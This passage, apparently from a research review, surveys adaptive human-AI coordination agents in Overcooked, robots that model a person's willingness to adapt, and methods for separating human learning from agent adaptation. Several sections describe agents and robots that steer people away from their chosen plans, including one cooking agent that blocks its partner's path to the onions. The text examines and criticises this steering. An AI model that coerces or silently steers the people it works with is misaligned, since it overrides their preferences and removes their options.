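The people in the study still did well with CooT. Their average score was 63.5, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of them chose CooT as the best partner. Nine people commented that it adapted to them, but three said the same of a plain imitator that saw only the current state of the kitchen and could not learn anything about them. CooT's lead in adaptivity ratings was small, at 3.1 against 2.9 for the next best agent.

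### Changing skills in the middle of a game

*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* describes an agent, IAD, that can change its response during a game without identifying its partner's type. One part of the network, the manager, uses a memory of the game so far to pick one of six skills (five in Forced Coordination). Another part chooses the individual moves for that skill. The network also learns when to end a skill so that the manager can choose again.

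In earlier agents of this kind, the skills tended to become alike. IAD therefore gets an extra reward for moving differently under different skills:

$$r_{\text{extra}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,k)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $k$ is the current skill and $\bar\pi$ is the average behaviour over all the skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each one. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same quantity to check whether their agents treated partners differently. Here it is part of the training.

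The researchers recruited 30 people on Mechanical Turk, and 24 completed both sessions, one with IAD and one with HiPT, an earlier agent that also has a manager and skills. The paper reports that scores were 22% to 47% higher with IAD, but the averages in its table show gains of 30% to 75% across the five kitchens. The smallest gain was in Coordination Ring, where the average score was 46 with HiPT and 60 with IAD, and the largest was in Forced Coordination, where the averages were 20 and 35. The paper reports no significance tests for the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

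IAD's training partners kept the same policy throughout each game, and the researchers did not test the agent by swapping its partner mid-game. They recorded sessions of about 80 seconds in which a real person varied their play, going round the ring clockwise or anticlockwise. The agent used different skills with different patterns of human movement. The researchers demonstrated this in a few sessions and did not report how often the agent chose a suitable skill or how long it took.

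### A new program and a changing person

Replacing one program with another differs from one person changing gradually because the partner's skill and preferences all change at once, and the new program has no experience with the agent. A person who changes strategy usually keeps most of their skill and remembers how the agent has behaved.

A gradual change can be easier for an agent to handle, because its old response will still work fairly well for a while, but it is harder to detect. In the two-type example, a person halfway between the types would make moves that fit both about equally well, so the weights would stay near one half and chance would decide which type was ahead. The agent might then switch back and forth between two responses while the person tried to settle into a new routine. Such styles also fall between the clusters, and the TALENTS team acknowledges that their agent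 can only handle new partners who behave much like the programs in its training data.

The swaps were also scheduled, like the job changes in CBPR's tests, so they don't show how an agent copes with a person who changes in response to it. Estimating the partner's type faster does not help in that case, because the agent would have to predict how its own behaviour will change what the person does next.

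TALENTS makes no such prediction. *From Following to Leading* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis by the first author of the TALENTS papers, takes this up as the next step. Its agent models how its teammate learns and uses the model to steer both players towards a better convention. The thesis also introduces ChefBench, an extended version of Overcooked with 147 recorded games between people, and finds that teams with an agent still perform substantially worse than human teams.

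## Telling the person's learning from the agent's adaptation

TALENTS and CooT change their behaviour during play, and so do the people who play with them. If a team scores more in its fifth game than in its first, the agent may have adapted to the person, or the person may have got better at the game or learned the agent's habits. The team score does not separate these causes. This problem is easiest to see when a study's agent adapts only once, between two games with the same person.

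### One game to learn from

Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, built an agent that adapts to a person by watching how they move. It trained on the 2019 recordings of people cooking in pairs, about eight pairs per kitchen, and never used the score. Its network describes each partner with a short list of numbers, $\phi$, and turns the state of the kitchen $s$ into a table $G(s)$ with one column per action. The probability of action $a$ is then

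$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big([\phi\,G(s)]_a\big).$$

With a new person, the agent starts from a random $\phi$. After a game, it keeps $G$ fixed and adjusts $\phi$ to make the person's moves in that game more probable. Because the same formula predicts both players' moves, the new $\phi$ also changes the agent's own moves. The agent then plays more like the recorded teammate of a similar partner.

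The agent adapts to how the person plays in the first game. If the person spent that game learning the controls, the agent has adapted to a beginner, and the person may play differently in the next game.

Shih and colleagues call this the low-rank agent because only a few numbers describe each partner. They compared it with four other adaptive agents, first by pairing all five with programs that imitated recorded people, and then in a study with 50 people, 40 from the recruitment site Prolific and 10 local. Each person played two 40-second games in Counter Circuit with each agent, in random order.

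| Agent | How it handles different partners | Score with imitators, before and after adapting | Score with people, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | Short list of numbers, combined with the kitchen state by multiplication | 21, then 24 | 26 |
| Latent space | Learned description of the partner, fed into one network with the kitchen state | 21, then 22 | 20 or more |
| Multi-task | One network that receives the partner's label along with the kitchen state | 23, then 21 | Under 20 |
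| Modular | Separate parts of the network for the game and the partner | 17, then 19 | Under 20 |
| Meta-learning | Training that makes a single adjustment step as useful as possible | 7, then 9 | Under 20 |

The imitator scores are averages over five kitchens, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Shih and colleagues plot the "before" scores for the games with people but don't give the numbers. Their hypothesis and significance test both concern the second game, in which the low-rank agent beat each of the others (p < .05). The random order makes this comparison fair, but the low-rank agent could have led in the first game too, so its lead in the second does not show that adapting produced it.

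### How much of a gain could be practice

The imitators cannot learn, so any gain with them comes from the agent or from chance. The low-rank agent gained three points, while the other agents' scores changed by between minus two and plus two, with a margin of error of about two points on most scores. So adapting helped little with these partners. If the low-rank agent gained much more than three points with people, the extra gain would most likely come from the people's own learning. But the agent might also adapt more to people than to the imitators, which often broke down in unfamiliar situations and may have given it little to adapt to.

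The amount of practice also depends on the order of the games, which the paper's description leaves open. If people played both games with an agent back to back, they had one more game of practice by the "after" game than by the "before" game. If they went through all five agents and then through all five again, they had five more on average. If practice alone added one point per game, it would account for one point of the gain under the first schedule and five under the second.

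Even with perfect data, it may not be possible to divide the gain cleanly between the person's learning and the agent's adaptation. In this example with invented scores, the agent and the person each have an earlier and a later way of playing.

| | Person as in game one | Person as in game two |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 12 | 20 |
| Adapted agent | 18 | 24 |

The team's score rises from 12 to 24. Changing the person first raises it to 20, which credits 8 points to the person and 4 to the agent. Changing the agent first raises it to 18, which credits 6 points to each. The splits differ because some of what the person learned was how to work with the original agent, which is less useful once the agent has changed. An experiment with real people can measure the 12, the 20 and the 24. It cannot directly measure the 18, because the agent needs the person's first game in order to adapt,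 and by then the person has practised.

### A control agent that stays fixed

The simplest solution is to have some people play with an agent that starts out identical but never updates. In the design used by Shih and colleagues, the first game would be the same for everyone, and the second game with the fixed agent would give the 20 in the table. The difference between the 20 and the 24 is how much the agent's adaptation helps a person who has had one game of practice.

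*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with controls of this kind. Fifty people, ten per group, each played four games in each of two kitchens. In most groups, the agent was a small, readable decision tree. One group edited the tree between games. In another, the agent used the latest games to update a model of the person, then retrained with that model for five minutes. A third group could see the tree, but it never changed. A fourth played with the same fixed agent without seeing its tree. The fifth group played with a fixed Fictitious Co-Play agent.

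In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly over the four games. In the other kitchen, where players could work alone but earned more for soups of mixed ingredients, the two groups with changing agents improved (p < .01 for each) and the three with fixed agents did not. The retrained agent is most usefully compared with the fixed agent whose tree people could see, because both groups started with the same agent and display. This comparison suggests that four games of practice alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

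The evidence is still weak. The researchers tested each group's improvement separately, and a significant rise in one group of ten but not in another does not show that the first group improved more. The retrained agent's teams also did not do significantly better than the fixed tree's teams in the final game. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which never changed, had the highest-scoring teams in both kitchens, so an agent that improves during a session can still be a worse partner than one that starts well and stays the same.

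The control also has to be the same agent with its updating switched off, because how much practice raises the score depends on the partner. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, scores rose when people played with each other but stayed flat when they played with a fixed agent. A different fixed agent would give the wrong estimate of how much the person's learning contributed.

### Changing the order of games

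Most studies control for practice by varying the order in which people meet the agents. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, each with a different agent, in random order. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 130 students played five pairs of games. Each pair had one game with the paper's own agent, COLE, and one with a competing agent, in random order. This keeps practice from favouring one agent, but it does not show whether a team improves with a single agent because the person learns or because the agent adapts.

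A before-and-after study could use the same idea with three games. After the first game, the researchers would save both the original agent and the adapted one, and the person would play one game with each, in random order. Suppose the team scores 12 in game one, practice adds 3 points per game and adaptation adds 4. People who play with the original agent first score 15 and then 22, which is 7 points more with the adapted agent. People who play with the adapted agent first score 19 and then 18, which is 1 point more with the adapted agent. The average of the two differences is 4, the number of points adaptation adds. The method fails if people learn habits that suit only the agent they have just played with, because they would carry those habits into the next game.

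### Replaying a recorded person

Researchers could also record a person's play and test the earlier and later versions of the agent against the same recording. In Overcooked this soon fails because the recorded person can't respond to what the agent does differently. If the later agent takes an onion that the earlier one left on the counter, the recorded person will still walk over to pick it up.

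One weaker version that works is to show both agents the same recorded kitchen states and compare the moves they choose, without continuing the game. Shih and colleagues similarly used recordings of new pairs to check how well each agent predicted the moves of a partner's actual teammate. Comparing the moves shows whether the agent's choices changed in the right direction, but not how many points the change is worth.

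The other approach is to fit one imitator to the person's early games and another to their late ones, then pair each imitator with each version of the agent. That would fill all four cells of the table, including the one that experiments with people cannot fill. But a 40-second game provides very little data for training an imitator, and an imitator of a person who was learning does not itself learn.

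### Comparing slopes and testing with a new partner

If an agent updates only between games, any improvement within a game must come from the person, while a jump between games may come from either player. For agents that adapt continuously, researchers can compare how fast scores rise with different agents. Biswas and colleagues do this in *NestRL*, where scores stayed flat over a round with one agent and rose with the other. A steeper rise does not prove that the agent adapted, because a fixed agent with a simple, regular route would also be easy for people to learn.

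Taking the agent away tests the person's learning more directly. Chang, Jensen and colleagues did this in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024), using a version of Overcooked where a waiter recommends dishes and a chef cooks them. Some waiters trained for 75 minutes with a human chef, an agent that imitated human chefs, or a hand-written agent, while others had no training. Each waiter then played three games with each of two human chefs.

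During training, teams with a human chef scored highest and teams with the imitating agent lowest. When the waiters then played with somebody else, the groups' scores did not differ significantly, and even the untrained waiters did about as well. The test had only about 33 waiters in four groups, and they could watch replays of the chef's turns only during training, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Chang and colleagues also point out that their game records only the joint score, which makes it hard to tell who contributed more or whether anyone had learned or adapted.

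### High scores without teamwork

A joint score can also be high when the players barely cooperate. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes kitchens that require cooperation, such as Forced Coordination, from those where one player could finish a soup alone, such as Counter Circuit. It measures how often one player's action makes another's possible.

Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before a player can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true. An action by player $j$ at time $t$ and a later action by player $i$ are interdependent if

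$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}),\qquad i\neq j,$$

where "add" is the set of facts the earlier action makes true and "pre" the set of facts the later one needs. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the pair of actions qualifies. It counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup that the team delivers, and only if the players do not simply pass it back and forth.

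The researchers first paired four agents with a program that kept putting onions on the middle counter of Counter Circuit for its partner to cook. Teams with COLE made 0.6 constructive exchanges per game; they would have made about 4.4 if both players had followed the plan. The Fictitious Co-Play agent and HSP, Yu and colleagues' agent trained with private rewards, never used an onion from the counter in a way that led to a soup, and their teams scored nothing.

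The final study with people had 31 participants. The table gives averages per game. "Offers ignored" is the share of the person's attempts to start an exchange that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
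| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, score and constructive exchanges were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19). At the usual 20 points per soup, teams with COLE served nearly four soups per game, which takes about 11 onions, but made fewer than two constructive exchanges. The two players mostly cooked side by side. With HSP and Fictitious Co-Play, people earned points where the onion-passing program had earned none, presumably because they could stop passing onions and cook for themselves.

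In Forced Coordination the correlation was strong (r = 0.81), but the layout nearly guarantees this. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four exchanges per 20 points. The averages in the table match that ratio to within 2%, so the measure adds almost no information beyond the score.

The "offers ignored" figures also need some care, because an onion on the counter counts as an offer even if the person only put it down to free their hands. The figures could still help show who changed, since the person decides whether to make an offer and the agent mostly decides whether to take it up. Round-by-round figures would show which player's behaviour had changed, but Biswas and colleagues report only averages over games.

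### What recordings show about people changing

Very few researchers have used recorded games to measure how people's routes or roles change over repeated rounds with the same agent. Many studies could not measure this because each person played only one game with each agent, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Sarkar and colleagues published only totals for the conventions people followed.

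The most direct measurement is the growing share of deliveries in the CoGrid study, where 23 people each played 20 games in Cramped Room. The agent's policy was fixed, so the people must have started the shift. The researchers chart how many dishes each player delivered in each game, but they don't state the size of the change or report a test of it. They present the study as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive psychological experiment.

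Any such measurement also needs a baseline, because people vary their play even with no partner to react to. Chang and colleagues had 14 people play ten games each, controlling both waiter and chef, and sorted the games into three styles of cooking. Thirteen of the 14 played at least half their games in one style, but someone choosing at random among three equally common styles would do the same about 63% of the time. Of the 140 games, 52 fell outside the player's most common style. If a person playing with an agent changed style that often, it would not be evidence that they were responding to the agent.

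## Robots that model how willing a person is to adapt

Agents like CBPR and TALENTS notice when a person changes and then adapt. The robot in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) instead estimates how likely a person is to adopt its way of working, and uses the estimate to plan whether to insist or give way. The partners in the experiments below were real people, except for one scripted cook.

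The standard example is a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door or faces away from it. The researchers count facing the door as better because the robot's forward sensor can then detect the exit. A person who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

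### The bounded-memory adaptation model

The fullest account of the model is by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. They assume that a task has a few modes, which are complete ways of doing it, such as turning the table clockwise. The person remembers only the last $k$ steps. Let $m_H$ be the mode the person followed most often in those steps, and $m_R$ the mode the robot followed most often. If the two differ, the person's next mode is

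$$m_R\ \text{with probability}\ \alpha,\qquad m_H\ \text{with probability}\ 1-\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability. Someone with $\alpha=1$ switches to the robot's way after the first disagreement, and someone with $\alpha=0$ never switches. The model also allows a small chance of a random move. In the notation for non-stationary partners, the person follows a rule $\rho(b\mid s,h)$ with a short history $h$, so their changes are reactive.

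The researchers limit the memory partly because people who must act quickly do not weigh everything that has happened. The limit also keeps planning manageable, because the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with the memory length $k$.

The robot starts with five possible values of $\alpha$ for a new partner and treats them as equally likely. Each time the person faces a disagreement, the robot multiplies its belief in each value by the probability of what the person did, which is $\alpha$ for switching and $1-\alpha$ for refusing.

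| Refusals so far | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=1$ | Average $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

Before the task starts, a planning program computes the best action for every combination of table angle, recent modes and belief about $\alpha$. The program maximises the team's expected total reward, so the robot tests a person's willingness to switch only when what it learns is likely to be worth the delay. In the researchers' simulations, the robot gave way to a completely unadaptable partner after two steps.

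### Insist or give way: ten steps

In this example with invented numbers, a task lasts ten steps. Each step earns 10 points if both follow the robot's way, 6 if both follow the person's way, and nothing if they disagree. The person starts by following their own way and remembers one step ($k=1$), so once they switch to the robot's way, they stay with it.

If the robot gives way at once, the team earns 60. If it insists throughout, the team loses 10 points for every step the person holds out. The expected number of such steps is $1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^9$, so the expected total is

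$$100-10\cdot\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^{10}}{\alpha}.$$

If the robot insists, a person with $\alpha=0.5$ holds out for about two steps and the team earns about 80. With $\alpha=0.1$, the person holds out for about 6.5 steps and the team earns about 35. Insisting and giving way are equally good for the robot when $\alpha$ is about 0.23. In a task of 20 steps, this break-even point falls to about 0.11 because there is more time to benefit after the person switches.

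A robot that does not know $\alpha$ can insist for a while and give way if the person keeps refusing. If the five values of $\alpha$ are equally likely, giving way after two refusals earns about 71 points on average, compared with 64 for insisting throughout and 60 for giving way at once. Waiting for a third refusal is almost as good, but beyond that the robot can expect to lose more from the delay than it gains from a possible switch. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the person never switches in the same step that the robot gives way.

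People sometimes switch to the robot's way just as the robot switches to theirs, so the two still disagree. In a pilot study with 30 people and $k=1$, Nikolaidis and colleagues saw the person and the robot oscillate like this in 23% of cases. When a person briefly tried the robot's way and then went back to their own, the robot had just changed sides too, so it mistook the return for adaptation. With $k=3$, the robot could detect that the person was returning to an old habit, and the researchers used this setting in the main study.

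### Carrying a table

The main study ran online through Mechanical Turk. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table, and a video showed it moving if the robot had chosen the same direction. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse direction look closer to completion, and the researchers dropped anyone who preferred the robot's direction from the start. After they also removed incomplete and inattentive responses, 69 people remained, split into three groups. One group worked with a robot that always turned the table its own way, so they could finish only by following it. The second did cross-training, in which the person and the robot swapped roles after the first run so that the robot could learn what the person wanted. The third worked with the robot that estimated $\alpha$.

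By the last run, 57% of people with the estimating robot had switched to its way, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = .036). The two groups had 46 people in total, so these figures correspond to 13 of 23 and 6 of 23. A standard correction for small samples would raise the p-value to about .07. A difference in this direction is expected, because the cross-trained robot had learned to do what the person wanted and its partners therefore had little reason to switch.

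People rated the robot that estimated their willingness to adapt as more trustworthy than the inflexible robot, which never gave way (p = .048), though satisfaction did not differ significantly. The researchers also tested whether the estimating robot's ratings were at most half a point below the cross-trained robot's on a five-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the results supported this for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration. About a fifth of the people who worked with the inflexible robot commented negatively on its behaviour, and some of them blamed its engineers.

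### What people learn from a robot that gives way

In the model, $\alpha$ is a fixed trait during a task. In two more experiments, Nikolaidis and colleagues reset the robot's belief partway through and checked whether people behaved the same way the second time.

In the first, 43 people carried the table four times, with the reset after the second run. The researchers expected that people who had got their way would trust the robot more and so become more willing to follow it. Their trust did rise, but only 13% of them switched in the second half. Those who held out had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task, since their way had worked. Overall, 47% of people followed the robot in the first half and 53% in the second, not a significant difference.

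In the second experiment, 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway. The researchers asked each person which side they preferred and set the robot to head for the same side. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again. Several said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. Of those who had adapted with the table, only half adapted in the hallway. Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second (p = .028), but explained only about 12% of the variation.

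A person's willingness to adapt depends partly on what the robot has done before. If a robot gives way after two refusals, people learn to refuse twice, and because the robot resets its belief, it then treats them as strangers. In the ten-step example, a person who has learned this behaves as if $\alpha$ were close to zero, and the robot loses the first three steps every time. A robot with a longer memory could avoid this by giving way at once to people who had held out before, but then it would never learn whether they had become more flexible. A richer model of the person does not remove the problem entirely, because no agent can adapt to every partner who adapts in return, as the next section explains.

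### A joystick and two bottles

A person and a robot carrying a table together cannot make progress while they disagree, so even a robot rewarded only for finishing the task benefits from taking the person's wishes into account. When the person instead steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm's movements affect the task, so a robot that maximised task reward would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for every step in which the person would see the robot heading for a different goal from their own.

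The task was to clear two bottles off a table. The robot had to infer which bottle the person wanted from their noisy joystick movements, and also how adaptable the person was. Reaching the better bottle first earned 11 points and reaching the other first earned 10. Each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32, so the extra point offset about three steps of disagreement. In an example run, the robot started by moving straight ahead, which is consistent with going for either bottle, and watched whether the person kept pushing towards the bottle they wanted.

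The researchers recruited 51 people locally to work with a physical robot arm. Each person first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. Everyone did the task three times.

Nine of the 16 people whose robot estimated their willingness to adapt guided it to the better bottle in the last run, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed their wishes ever changed their choice. Both groups had equal practice with the controls, so this comparison is good evidence that the robot's behaviour caused the switches. The remaining 18 people worked with a robot that went to the better bottle whatever they did.

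People trusted the estimating robot more than the one that ignored them (p = .010) and rated the collaboration higher (p = .017). The robot that always followed the person received the highest trust ratings, but they were not significantly higher than the estimating robot's. The researchers had told people in these two groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They do not mention warning the people whose robot ignored them, so surprise may explain some of that group's lower trust.

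The gain in performance also depends partly on how the researchers scored the task. One bottle was better only because they gave it an extra point, and they chose that bottle because the person wanted the other one. The experiment shows that a robot can change what people choose without a large loss of trust, but not that people end up better off.

### Asking instead of pushing

In these experiments the robot could only push and wait, but in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), it could also speak. The researchers added a second number to their model of each person, called compliance, which is the probability of following a spoken command. They estimated both numbers from data instead of assuming all values were equally likely. A person's adaptability was the number of times they switched to the robot's way divided by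 the number of disagreements. Most people obeyed the first command, so compliance was generally higher than adaptability.

They then tested the robot on the online table task with 151 people and added stronger wording in a follow-up with 52 more.

| What the robot could do besides turning the table | People who adopted its way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say that it thought it knew the best way | 79% |
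| Say that it knew the best way | 90% |
| Tell the person which way to turn the table | 100% |

The command did significantly better than turning the table alone (p < .001) and better than the first claim to know best (p = .003). The first claim did not differ significantly from saying nothing or from the second claim. Trust in the commanding robot was statistically equivalent to trust in the silent one, but the researchers could not show equivalence for the robot that claimed to know best. Some participants doubted the claim or thought the robot felt superior to them.

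People accepted an order more readily than a reason, perhaps because the robot's explanation did not mention the sensor or the door and so gave them no reason they could check. A command also removes doubt about what the robot wants, while someone who only finds that the table will not move has to guess. The 100% may also reflect who took part, because online workers are paid to follow instructions and had no stake in which way the table faced.

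### Learning to steer from recorded games

The robot's designers could list both ways of turning a table, but nobody can list all the ways a cook in Overcooked might react to a partner. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had an agent learn these reactions from recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings, without playing any games. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward a player can expect after taking that action. The method lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings, because it has no evidence about them.

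These estimates can combine pieces of different games. In one recording, a player changes their mind and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. Since a nearby plate often leads to a served soup, leaving a plate near a partner gets a higher estimate, even if nobody in the recordings did so to influence a partner.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games between pairs of people playing for the usual score. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other knowing. The agent then had to play under new rules. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup was worth double if the person delivered it, and in Forced Coordination, a soup made only of tomatoes was worth double. Ten people played, with 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. According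 to *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* (Science News Explores), nobody told the players about the bonuses, so the agent could collect them reliably only by influencing its partner.

In the first kitchen, teams with the new agent averaged about 220 points, roughly 50% more than teams with the next best agent. In the second, they averaged about 165, roughly double what the other teams scored. Of the other agents, two were trained to imitate the recorded play and one was trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In one game, the new agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped their onion and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way.

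In the second experiment, the researchers gave the agent an estimate of its partner's current strategy, which a network inferred from the recent history of play. The estimate could change during a game, though the training discouraged sudden jumps. The researchers recorded 20 new games in each of two kitchens where players can get in each other's way. Soups made only of tomatoes were again worth double, and only one player in each pair knew this. The goal was for the agent to change the person's habits, not just their next move. In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. The same ten people tested the agents. According to Science News Explores, the version with the strategy estimate scored about 50% more than the version without it. It also beat an agent that received the same history but had no separate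 training to interpret it.

The most convincing evidence that the scores came from influencing people is a test in which the researchers paired all the agents with a program that always picked up onions. The agents scored about the same, so the better one was not simply better at cooking. The researchers also report that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and take this to show that people had changed. But nobody can serve a soup until the pot has been filled and the soup has cooked, so a team would earn less at the start even if the partner never changed.

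It is also unclear how often the steering worked. The paper describes individual games but does not count how many people picked up an offered plate, or how many kept choosing tomatoes after the agent stopped blocking the onions. The second count would show whether the agent had changed people's habits or only kept them from reaching the onions. All the averages come from ten people, who may also have learned about the tomato bonus by playing many games.

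Recordings of human pairs can help teach an agent how people adapt to it when the reaction doesn't depend on who caused it. In the plate example, a person nearby may pick up the plate whether a human or a program put it there. The recordings would be less help in predicting how someone reacts to an agent that blocks their path for the tenth time.

### Later work on mutual adaptation

Researchers have since studied mutual adaptation in many other settings. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that more than half of it was from the last four years. They classified 84% of the studies as two-way adaptation and 6% as one-way. The rest covered both kinds or did not specify the kind.

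The classification is limited evidence that both sides changed. The review looked for studies of two-way adaptation, so a high share was to be expected. It also included some studies that used the term "mutual adaptation" although only the agent adapted. Kumar and colleagues borrow a definition that separates "co-adaptation" from "co-learning", terms they found researchers use interchangeably. In co-adaptation, partners adjust to the task and to each other. In co-learning, they alternate between this and a stage in which they sustain successful behaviour by communicating about it.

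Many of the later studies are small. The review lists an 18-person search-and-navigation study of joint adaptation patterns, a 36-person experiment on negotiating by touch, a 10-person study of interfaces controlled by body movement, and a marble-maze game with two people. A search-and-rescue study of an agent that adapts to individuals is larger, with 108 people. The tasks differ so much that adaptation rates from the table experiments cannot simply be applied to them.

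### Is it acceptable to steer a partner?

The robots and cooking agents in this section try to steer people away from what they had chosen to do, often without saying why. This could override preferences that people have good reasons for, and people who notice may stop trusting the machine.

In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) justify letting a robot steer its human partner because the robot may have information that the person lacks, which it would waste by always deferring. They even describe a robot that fails on purpose to teach its partner what it can and cannot do. Their robot gives way to people who insist, and people trusted it about as much as a robot that always deferred, which addresses the worry that steering reduces trust.

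The trust ratings are only partly reassuring. People gave them after a few minutes on a task that hardly mattered to them, and a person may trust a machine because they have not noticed it steering them. The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the robot was right to insist. In the table task, a person's preference affects the robot's plan only through $\alpha$, which measures how readily they yield, not how much they care. The robot cannot distinguish someone who gives up a strong preference out of politeness from someone who has none. The joystick study partly addresses this, because its penalty for disagreement gives the person's wishes some weight, though the same weight for everyone.

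People can also have reasons that the robot's model leaves out. Among those who adapted with the table but not in the hallway, 29% said that they were on the correct side, because people should walk on the right. The model did not include that rule, and the robot's preferred side was better only because the researchers had made it so.

Hong and colleagues say that an agent that knows more than its partner can coach it, but an agent with the wrong objective can make people do worse. They give recommender systems as an example and say that agents need a proper sense of their own uncertainty. Their experiments test only the favourable case, in which the agent knows the true score and both players share it. A person who didn't know about the tomato bonus would presumably have wanted it, which makes the steering easier to defend.

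Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 Overcooked study, objected more to the method than to the aim. He told Science News Explores that an AI blocking someone's path may be fine in a game, but that blocking access to other places or to information would be dangerous. He added that people have no good way yet to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept, such as arguing for a strategy but not forcing it on them. Deployed assistants raise the same problem, and what the person wants is much less certain.

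The difference between arguing and forcing matters in these experiments too. A person can ignore a plate left on the counter, but an agent standing in front of the onions takes away one of their options. The robot with the table could ask, and everyone it asked went along, with no measurable loss of trust compared with a silent robot. That makes silent pushing hard to justify when a machine can speak. The cooking agent could not speak, so it could influence the person only with plates and its own position in the kitchen.

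## A proof that no agent can adapt to every adapting partner

The robot with the table could plan how to influence people because its designers had assumed a rule for how people adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether an agent could instead learn during play how its partner reacts. They prove that no agent can do this reliably with every partner, even if none of its mistakes permanently prevents cooperation. The paper is purely mathematical, and its partners are rules for choosing moves, not people or running programs.

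### What the agent could have earned

The game is much simpler than Overcooked. At each step, the agent and its partner choose actions simultaneously, and a table gives the payoff for each pair. The table never changes, and play never ends. The agent knows the table but not the partner's rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Let $V(\pi,\rho)$ be the agent's average payoff per step in the long run when it follows strategy $\pi$ and the partner follows $\rho$. Let $E$ be a short list of simple strategies that the agent could have used instead, such as always choosing the same action. The agent's adaptive regret is

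$$R(\pi,\rho)=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\rho)-V(\pi,\rho).$$

The agent's regret is how much less it earns than it would have earned by playing the best strategy on the list from the start. $V(e,\rho)$ includes the partner's reactions to $e$. An older measure, external regret, changes the agent's moves but keeps the partner's fixed, much like testing a new agent against a recording of a person.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where the two measures give different results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Two players who both use tit-for-tat always cooperate and earn 0.6 each per step. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1.0, so each player has an external regret of 0.4 per step for not always defecting. But a tit-for-tat partner would respond to constant defection by defecting,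 and the defector would earn 0.2 per step from the second step on. When the partner's reaction is counted, cooperating therefore earns 0.4 more per step from then on.

### Partners who never forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek start with a small game. The names of the actions are added here for clarity.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
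| Agent goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner goes left as long as the agent does, but plays safe forever once the agent goes right. Another does the same with left and right swapped. An agent that always goes left earns 2 per step with the first partner, as does one that always goes right with the second.

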